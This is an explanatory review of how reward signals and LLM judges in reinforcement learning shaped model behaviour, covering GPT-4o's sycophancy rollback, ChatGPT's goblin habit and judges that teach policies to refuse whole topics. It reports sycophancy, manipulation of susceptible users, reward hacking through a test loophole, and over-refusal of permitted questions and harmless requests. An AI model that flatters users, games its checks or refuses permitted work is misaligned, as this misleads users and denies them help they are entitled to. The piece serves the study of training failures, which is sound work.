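| 2 | +0.6 | 98% |

Above a weight of 1.25, training encourages flattery instead of suppressing it. A developer who tested each scorer separately would not detect this, because both still rate every answer as before.

Testing each change separately can fail in the same way. Suppose the user signal adds 0.6 to the flattering answer's score and another change adds 0.5. With only one change, the total is −0.4 or −0.5, so training still discourages flattery. With both, the total is +0.1 and training encourages it. This fits OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually.

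The primary signal can also lose influence without anyone lowering its weight. GRPO, for example, usually takes the difference between each answer's score and the group average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a developer adds an independent signal that varies as much as the primary one, the standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the primary signal's influence on the policy falls by about 29%. OpenAI has not said which algorithm it used for the update.

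*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more generally that weights are an unreliable way to control trade-offs, because reward signals differ in scale, distribution and calibration. It proposes training a separate policy on each signal and merging the policies, so that developers can adjust the balance without retraining. Adding scores also hides differences between answers, since an answer with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for approval gets the same total as one with the scores reversed. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this can leave a policy stuck on a shortcut even when every signal is valid.

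### How strongly people reward agreement

All this assumes that users' ratings favour flattery, but OpenAI says only that they sometimes favour more agreeable answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had already reported that both people and reward models sometimes prefer sycophantic answers to truthful ones.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured people's bias toward answers that agree with the user in three public datasets. A language model graded how far each answer agreed. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harm data, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgments in five countries.

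Much of this agreement was deserved, because the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement therefore seems to depend a great deal on who gives the ratings and what they think they are rating.

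Even a margin of ten points can have a large effect after training. If agreeableness alone explained the result in Anthropic's data, a Bradley-Terry reward model would score the more agreeable answer about 0.35 points higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under that reward model would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by about 35.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition for a prompt that contains a false belief. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of agreeing with the belief by

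$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]}$$

where both averages run over the reference model's answers. With gentle training, what matters is which group has the higher average score. With strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can tip the balance even if corrections score higher on average.

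Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They used many prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a response, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

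Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to this bias because the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Someone who holds a false belief will tend to like an answer that repeats it, while an independent labeller may not share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it. The large margin in Chatbot Arena, whose voters also judge answers to their own prompts, is consistent with the conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

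Five months before the incident, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warned about training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained a safety-tuned Llama model on ratings from simulated users, some of whom approved when it encouraged drug use or violence, and within a few rounds it learned to do so. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little or no change. The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such ratings but not how common they are in practice.

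Some evidence also suggests that preference data isn't generally to blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

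This is a good reason to check the fine-tuning data too, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4o. The open models learned from fixed preference pairs, through DPO or a similar method, rather than from their own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The April update also made an existing assistant much more sycophantic in one step.

Some of the flattery may have come from memory rather than from the reward. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in a controlled test of 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

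### Tests that measured the same approval

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect a model that gave bad encouragement to someone who meant no harm.

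OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the new version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too quick to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

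The A/B test was poor evidence because it measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. In the invented example, raising the user signal's weight to 1.5 increases the share of flattering answers from 10% to 45%. Average user approval rises by 0.28 points, while the average primary-signal score falls by 0.35. The update would therefore look like an improvement in an A/B test, whether or not its answers were better for users.

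Later experiments found that people tend to approve of sycophantic assistants. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

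Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and compared its accuracy with users' ratings. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model was right 81.9% of the time if told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% if told to agree. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Making the model more sycophantic than its default did not raise ratings significantly, but each of the two user studies had only about 50 people per version and could have missed a modest gain. So an approval test may penalise frankness more reliably than it rewards extra flattery.

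Replacing users with automated judges is risky. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language models used as evaluators preferred sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time. A more independent check measures something flattery cannot improve, such as whether the model keeps a correct answer when the user objects.

### What OpenAI changed

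After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence against a model is testers' judgment. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

The company had also said in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if people come to regret following bad advice. But HH also did well on daily return visits, so using feedback from beyond a single answer does not by itself remove the bias. The commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end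 of the year.

OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5 by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a training signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI does not say whether the grader used in training also produced these results. If it did, the results would leave out any kinds of flattery that the grader fails to detect.

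Shapira and colleagues calculate that the smallest penalty needed to stop training from increasing sycophancy is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio in their formula. In the invented example with a total of +0.2, the penalty is 0.2 points, which brings flattery back to the reference model's 10%. The penalty doesn't reduce flattery below that level, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs. The policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a belief through selective framing.

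A grader's instructions can also bring sycophancy back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 desirable-sounding values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy and had a language model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". A small Llama model trained with these instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. For supportiveness, the difference was six percentage points. The effect is modest, but it appeared without anyone asking for sycophancy. Tests for sycophancy can catch this kind of mistake, but they would not have caught the style reward that later made ChatGPT mention goblins.

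## A style reward that made ChatGPT mention goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. The company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked it to include those words. After the launch, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time. It traced the cause only after the habit became much stronger with GPT-5.4, a few months later.

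The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors. Barron Roth, a product manager, said ChatGPT called a flaw in his code a "classic little goblin", and he counted more than 20 such mentions. The quotation comes from a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*.

### Tracing the habit to one reward

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added instructions to the system prompt. The Nerdy instructions told the model to be a playful, wise and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

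The instructions themselves invite whimsy, so some concentration was to be expected. They don't easily explain the growth. A chart from OpenAI compares goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 with those in GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | decrease | below 1 |

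OpenAI suspected that the cause was the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. Reinforcement learning produces many answers to the same task, and the company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that did not. Comparing answers within a task controls for the fact that some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, call for more goblins than others. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, because it gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

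If the reward were unrelated to the words, we would expect a figure of around half. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the advantage, or report a training run without the reward. The advantage need not have been large, because by the first section's formula, with $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.37 points for answers with goblins makes them about 40 times as common, as long as they remain rare.

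### How a reward for playfulness can favour a word

Training with a scorer can make a word more common even if the word itself doesn't affect the score, because the word may appear more often in the style that scores well. Suppose the scorer gives 1 point to playful answers and 0 to plain ones, and "goblin" appears in 2% of playful answers and 0.1% of plain ones. If half the answers are playful at first, about 1% of all answers contain the word. If training then makes every answer playful, 2% will.

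This mechanism can only make the word as common as it already was among playful answers. Answers under the Nerdy prompt were presumably already playful, so a fortyfold rise probably had a more direct cause. OpenAI says it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". A scorer might do that if it treats a creature metaphor as good evidence of playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in an otherwise identical answer and scoring both versions would test this, but OpenAI does not report such a test.

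Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already writes occasionally, so the model must have mentioned goblins sometimes before the reward reinforced the habit. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, traces the habit to GPT-4o using its author's chat history. It points to people on Tumblr and Reddit who call themselves goblins, as in "art goblin". One person's chats are weak evidence for when the habit began, but OpenAI also acknowledges that it may have started before GPT-5.1. The model could therefore have picked up the phrase from human writing, and the reward could then have made it more frequent.

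### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from other responses. To see whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked the words during training in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

We would expect mentions to rise by the same proportion under every prompt if training changed something that all prompts share. To choose each word, a language model gives every candidate a number, called a logit, and turns these numbers into probabilities. If training adds the same amount to the logit of "goblin" under every prompt, it multiplies the word's odds by the same factor. Because the word is rare, its probability rises by about the same factor too. For example, mentions of goblins might rise from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.03%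 of other answers.

The chart of released models looks different, with mentions up about fortyfold in Nerdy but only 1.6-fold in the default personality. The two measurements are not directly comparable, because one follows samples during training and the other compares released models in use. OpenAI does not explain the difference. Later training may have suppressed the habit outside the playful personalities, or those personalities may also have had rewards that favoured mentions of creatures.

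Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled version of the case on two small open models. They fine-tuned the models on thousands of answers that mention goblins, always under the same system prompt, and then tried other prompts. They hypothesise that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. The effects of training should therefore spread widely across prompts if it alters this default persona, but stay limited to that persona if it is done under a distinctive one.

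| Fine-tuning on goblin answers | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") | 56–60% | 39–51% |
| Persona prompts | 64% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompts | 73% | 68% |

The second row is surprising given what happened at OpenAI. One of the persona prompts tested was the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, and a habit trained under it hardly spread. The rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. The third row may explain the difference, because once earlier training had put goblins into the default persona, further training under a persona prompt raised the rate of goblin mentions everywhere. ChatGPT's models go through many rounds of training, so the default persona may already have had the habit by the time the Nerdy reward acted on GPT-5.4.

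Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more readily than fine-tuning on fixed answers. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on programming problems with a loophole that let it define its own test function and get full reward for wrong code. They trained it under a prompt describing an expert programmer. The model exploited the loophole in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. However, the expert programmer prompt is much closer to an ordinary assistant than the Nerdy prompt is, and they did not use reinforcement learning to train a model to mention goblins. How much of ChatGPT's habit spread directly from the reward is therefore still unknown.

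Good habits can spread in the same way. In a 2026 experiment, OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a much broader run. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and improved on tests of deception and harmful advice in domains and tasks the added training had not covered.

### Model outputs as training data

The habit also spread through the training data. Companies reuse their models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, because this costs far less than having people write them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, so the policy writes that word more often. Developers then put some of the policy's answers into the fine-tuning data, and the model trained on those answers becomes even more likely to use the word.

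Imitation alone would roughly preserve the word's frequency. The frequency grows if developers also train the new model with a reward that favors the word, or if they select the answers they reuse with a scorer that favors it. As an extreme example, suppose 2% of answers mention goblins, and developers keep the highest-scoring of every four answers, using a scorer that always ranks answers with goblins above those without. The share in the fine-tuning data is then $1 - 0.98^4$, or 7.8%. If the next model reproduces that share and the developers repeat the process, the share reaches 28%. OpenAI has not said how it selected the answers.

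Reuse also separates the habit from the prompt that first produced it. An answer that mentions a goblin in reply to an ordinary question becomes an example of how the model should talk by default. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the habits that spread came from examples with a generic prompt.

This helps explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, though it never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause. When the company searched the model's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

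### The fixes and their limits

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering. This could eliminate only the mentions made under that personality, about two thirds of the total. For later training, the company removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. Both steps were needed, because later models would have learned the habit from examples already in the data, even without the reward. Filtering by word is crude because it leaves in answers that have the same mannerism but don't mention a listed creature.

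These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed that it often mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other animals or creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction became public before OpenAI explained it, and it appeared twice in the same prompt, as Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reported.

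A prompt changes what a model writes but leaves the trained tendency in place. OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted it to mention goblins again. Instructions may also fail to suppress a tendency fully. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to accept every harmful request, then gave it a prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

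They also tested a way to confine a habit to the training prompt. It adds a KL penalty measured under the default prompt, so the model can change under the training prompt but has to keep its old behaviour elsewhere. When the goblin habit was trained under the generic assistant prompt with this penalty, goblins appeared in 61–64% of answers under that prompt and only 4–6% under other prompts. In the programming experiment, the penalty reduced exploitation of the loophole to at most 0.2%. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, close to the 45.4% reached without a penalty. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the exploitation, but accuracy rose only to 40.7%. These averages varied by a few points between runs.

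The method would suit a deliberately odd personality like Nerdy, but it has to start from a model without unwanted habits. The penalty preserves whatever the model already does by default, including mentioning goblins if it learned to do so from its fine-tuning data.

### Errors that nobody can count

OpenAI could trace this error closely because the word "goblin" is easy to count. A text search can check millions of answers for it, and few answers need the word, so even a small excess is noticeable. Investigators could compare personalities, model versions and stages of training without asking anyone to judge an answer. The flattery in GPT-4o was much harder to measure because someone has to decide whether praise is deserved.

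Even so, finding the goblins took large samples of ordinary use. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written just before OpenAI's explanation, describes an hour of simple tests on GPT models. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" ten times out of ten. In ten answers about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The post wrongly concluded that the evidence pointed away from RLHF as the cause. Meanwhile Arena, a site where people compare language models, had plotted the rise of creature words in its traffic, where models were not instructed to avoid them.

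The tests failed partly because their prompts were about creatures or fantasy, while the habit showed up in metaphors about other things. Samples of ten answers were also too small to catch a habit that shows up in, say, one in a hundred.

A word count would miss many learned habits. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici argues that people focused on goblins because the word is funny and easy to detect, and that the same training could spread a preferred form of argument or a lower tolerance for negativity. The goblin case gives no estimate of how common such habits are.

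OpenAI's audit also depended on knowing which words to look for. OpenAI sorted answers by whether they contained "goblin" or "gremlin", which it checked for because a researcher had happened to notice them. Comparing word frequencies between model versions could pick up other odd words automatically. It would probably miss a scorer that slightly favoured reassuring answers about drug doses, because those answers could use much the same words as careful ones.

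## How a judge's doubts about one category taught a model to stop answering

A judge can also be wrong about a whole topic, which a word count would not reveal. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used short factual questions, where they could check every answer, to study which of a judge's errors affect a policy's behaviour on questions outside its training set. Errors about single answers had almost no effect on that behaviour. But when a judge rejected most of the right answers about one kind of subject, the policy stopped answering questions of that kind.

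### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Yue and Vance trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 814 runs with GRPO. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions from one of three public trivia datasets and tested it on about 750 others. The policy could answer or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering gave a higher average reward than "I don't know" only if the grader accepted more than half of the answers.

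Some runs graded answers with an answer key, and others with one of five open judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters. The judges did not see the correct answer and estimated the probability that the model's answer was right. With the usual threshold of 0.5, they were too lenient to teach models to abstain. On PopQA, the dataset behind most of the results below, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the Qwen3.5 judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

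Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers. For the Qwen3.5 judge grading Llama, an answer needed a probability above 0.98 to be accepted. The judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

A grader this strict must reject many right answers. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the grader accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least $1 - A/\rho$ of the right ones. Llama got 83% of its answers right, so a judge that accepts 35% must reject at least 58% of the right ones. The judge's biases determine which right answers it rejects.

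### Twelve verdicts about former states

Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the strict Qwen3.5 judge rejected 11 of those answers. To measure the effect, Yue and Vance tested Llama on the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in the training questions. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training with this judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 former states, including the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but for only 1% of the present-day ones.

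Three other judges had similar effects at the same strictness. Depending on the judge, Llama refused to name 89–98% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen refused 53–82%. Strictness alone explains part of this. An answer key that also rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall abstention rate, led Llama to refuse 50% of these capitals and Qwen 19%.

To test whether the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge in training with a fixed list of verdicts. They copied the Qwen3.5 judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. One version of the list accepted all twelve answers about former states, and another rejected all twelve. Llama refused 5% of the unseen questions about former states' capitals after training with the first version and 90% after training with the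 second. With both versions, it abstained on only 6–8% of ordinary test questions.

They also varied the number of rejections, using a copy of the Mistral judge's verdicts at the strictest setting:

| Rejected, out of the twelve | Former-state capitals Llama refused | Former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, which sometimes differed widely. With none of the twelve rejected, for example, Llama refused 9% in one run and 54% in the other. The overall pattern is still clear, and another control supports it. Some graders rejected whole types of question but no questions about capitals. Policies trained with these graders abstained on about two thirds or more of test questions, but refused at most 2% of questions about the capitals of former states.

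The judge's rejections were not mainly due to ignorance. In a check on another dataset, the strict Qwen3.5 judge correctly answered 67–81% of the questions whose right answers it had rejected, when asked them directly.

### Why the policy goes further than its judge

At the strictest setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of the correct former-state capitals that Llama gave, but only 46% of the correct present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused to give 89% of the former-state capitals and 5% of the present-day ones. With each of the four judges at this setting, Llama also refused to give most of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted.

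The reward explains how a difference in the judge's acceptance rates can turn into an all-or-nothing rule. The policy cannot consult the judge on a new question, so it has to decide from what it can recognise in the question. Suppose it recognises only that the question is about a former state. The OLMo judge accepts 16% of right answers about former states, so answering earns 0.16 on average. "I don't know" earns 0.5, so the best choice is to refuse every time. For present-day states, answering earns 0.54, so the best choice is to answer every time.

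This calculation does not predict exact refusal rates. When the grader rejected four of the twelve answers, answering all twelve questions would have earned 0.67 on average, yet Llama refused 85% of the unseen capitals. Training on related questions probably caused some of these refusals, since Llama refused 31% even when the grader accepted all twelve answers. Yue and Vance also tried to predict the differences between judges from expected rewards alone, and failed.

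### Isolated errors mostly stay put

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a grader's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as a keyword. Suppose a grader makes random errors, rewarding a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejecting a share $\rho^-$ of right ones. A right answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, but training still favours right answers as long as the gap is positive. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors are less predictable and can slow training, make it level off or make it collapse, depending on their type.

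Yue and Vance measured how far different errors spread by dividing their effect on new questions by their effect on training questions:

| Grader's error | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Rewards an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rewards wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects right answers to an arbitrary half of each question type | 0.04 |
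| Rejects right answers to eight whole question types | 0.77–0.87 |
| Rewards long wrong answers | 0.67 |

The policies memorised the wrong answers that the grader rewarded, one question at a time. When the untrained policy gave a wrong answer in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts, that answer became the trained policy's answer in 21–26% of cases if the grader rewarded it, and in 0.5% if the grader did not. The habit of writing long answers, however, spread across questions because a policy can write a long answer to any question, just as ChatGPT could put a goblin into almost any metaphor.

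The policies hardly learned a grader's correct knowledge either. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower on a 100-point scale than an untrained policy that samples 32 answers and abstains where they disagree most. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points higher than that baseline. Training therefore mainly taught the policies to do in one attempt what they could already do with 32 samples.

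Random errors can still do serious harm when the policy can refuse to answer. On one dataset, the answer key rejected 37–39% of right answers because their wording did not match, and these errors occurred across all kinds of question. If the policy's answer is right with probability $p$, it earns about $0.62p$ on average, which is more than the 0.5 earned by abstaining only when $p$ is above 0.81. After training with this key, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and Qwen said "I don't know" to every question in four of six runs.

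### What averages and juries miss

The ordinary test set contained only 11 former-state capitals that Llama knew, so refusing all of them would lower its accuracy on 750 questions by 1.5 points. The overall abstention rate doesn't reveal the problem either. Policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often but were trained with random rejections, so the judges mostly changed which questions the policies refused.

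A moderately strict judge can look like an improvement. When the Qwen3.5 and Mistral judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama scored almost as well as with the default threshold and gave only a third as many wrong answers. But it also refused to answer 42% of the questions about capitals of former states with the Qwen3.5 judge and 38% with the Mistral judge. These are averages, and individual runs varied widely, from 10% to 68% with the Qwen3.5 judge. The other two judges caused losses of only 3% and 7%.

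As with former states, the strict judges had rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Yue and Vance tested the trained policies on 2,569 new questions. Of the country questions that Llama had answered almost the same way every time before training, it refused 83% after training with the judges, 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

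They recommend counting a judge's rejections for each kind of question before training, using answers that the untrained policy gives consistently. This needs no labels, and it ranked the kinds almost the same way as a count based on labelled answers did. The count predicted fairly well which kinds Llama would refuse most at the strictest setting (a rank correlation of 0.65), but hardly at all at the moderate setting (0.14), so developers also need to break down refusals by kind after training.

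Using a jury of judges did not solve the problem. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers about former states. Llama then refused 95% of the questions about unseen capitals, and Qwen refused 85%. The jury was better overall than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it kept their shared doubts, much as an ensemble of reward models keeps its members' shared errors.

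Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how little a panel adds when its members make the same mistakes. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%. Kohli tested panels as evaluators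 and did not train policies with them, but the result fits what happened with the jury of five.

### The policy's own vote as the reward

Both models could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", policies trained with the strict judges gave the right capital for 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the former states they had refused to answer about. Most of these answers were the same as before training. The exception was runs in which the policy had come to refuse every question. Qwen policies that collapsed in this way with the faulty answer key were right on only 4% of questions when forced to answer, compared with 26% before training.

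Since the graders' knowledge barely carried over to new questions, Yue and Vance tried a grader without any. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". This method required 24,000 short answers per training set, while a judge has to grade up to 30,720 answers in every run.

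Across the six combinations of policy and dataset, self-voting scored an average of 0.2 points below the answer key, a difference that could be chance. Llama refused to name only 11% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen 9%. A stricter rule, requiring all 32 answers to agree, raised those figures to 59% and 24%.

The method did worst where the policy was overconfident, scoring 3.4 points below the answer key. On one dataset, Qwen's answers with 20 to 25 votes were right only 47% of the time, so training rewarded many bad guesses. Requiring 27 votes fixed this, but choosing that threshold takes labelled examples, and 100 labels gave only a rough estimate. A better grader is still worth having if it is affordable. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained on their own vote, and kept all the capitals.

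Self-voting would not work as a safety reward without another check. Agreement shows what a policy usually answers, and its usual answer to a dangerous request may be harmful.

### Does this explain over-refusal in safety training?

Yue and Vance studied abstention on factual questions, so applying their result to over-refusal in safety training is an inference. As a first step towards testing it, they had two untrained policies respond to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two judges scored the answers. The judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category, so the task could not test the mechanism, and Yue and Vance did not train a policy on it.

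The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives direct evidence that a one-sided safety reward causes refusals. It describes a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a safety classifier as the only scorer. An answer earned 1 if the classifier labelled it safe and 0 if it labelled it unsafe or controversial. The refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. If that figure covers the whole set, the policy refused at least 135 of the harmless prompts, or 64%. A second reward added a helpfulness score and penalised refusals, though less than unsafe answers. With this reward, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and a separate classifier still rated 98.1% of answers safe.

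Models also refuse more often when it is unclear whether a request is safe. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained models to answer or refuse questions about images, using a reward deliberately tilted towards refusal. An evaluator classed 42.6% of a small model's answers to clearly safe or unsafe requests as exploiting the reward, and 48.1% of its answers to ambiguous ones. A reward that compared answers with reference answers reduced these rates to 25.5% and 30.6%.

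Even without a faulty judge, a model can learn to refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a model trained to refuse help with a fake testimonial video may also learn to refuse harmless requests about making videos. They trained a Llama model by reinforcement learning with a rule-based safety reward, using a mix of harmful prompts and general harmless ones. Its refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 16.8% to 98.5%. When they replaced the general prompts with harmless versions of the harmful ones, the rate was 57.1%. The second model was somewhat easier to attack. On one test, 9.7% of harmful requests succeeded against it, compared with 0.3% against the first, but both figures were far below the original 84.6%.

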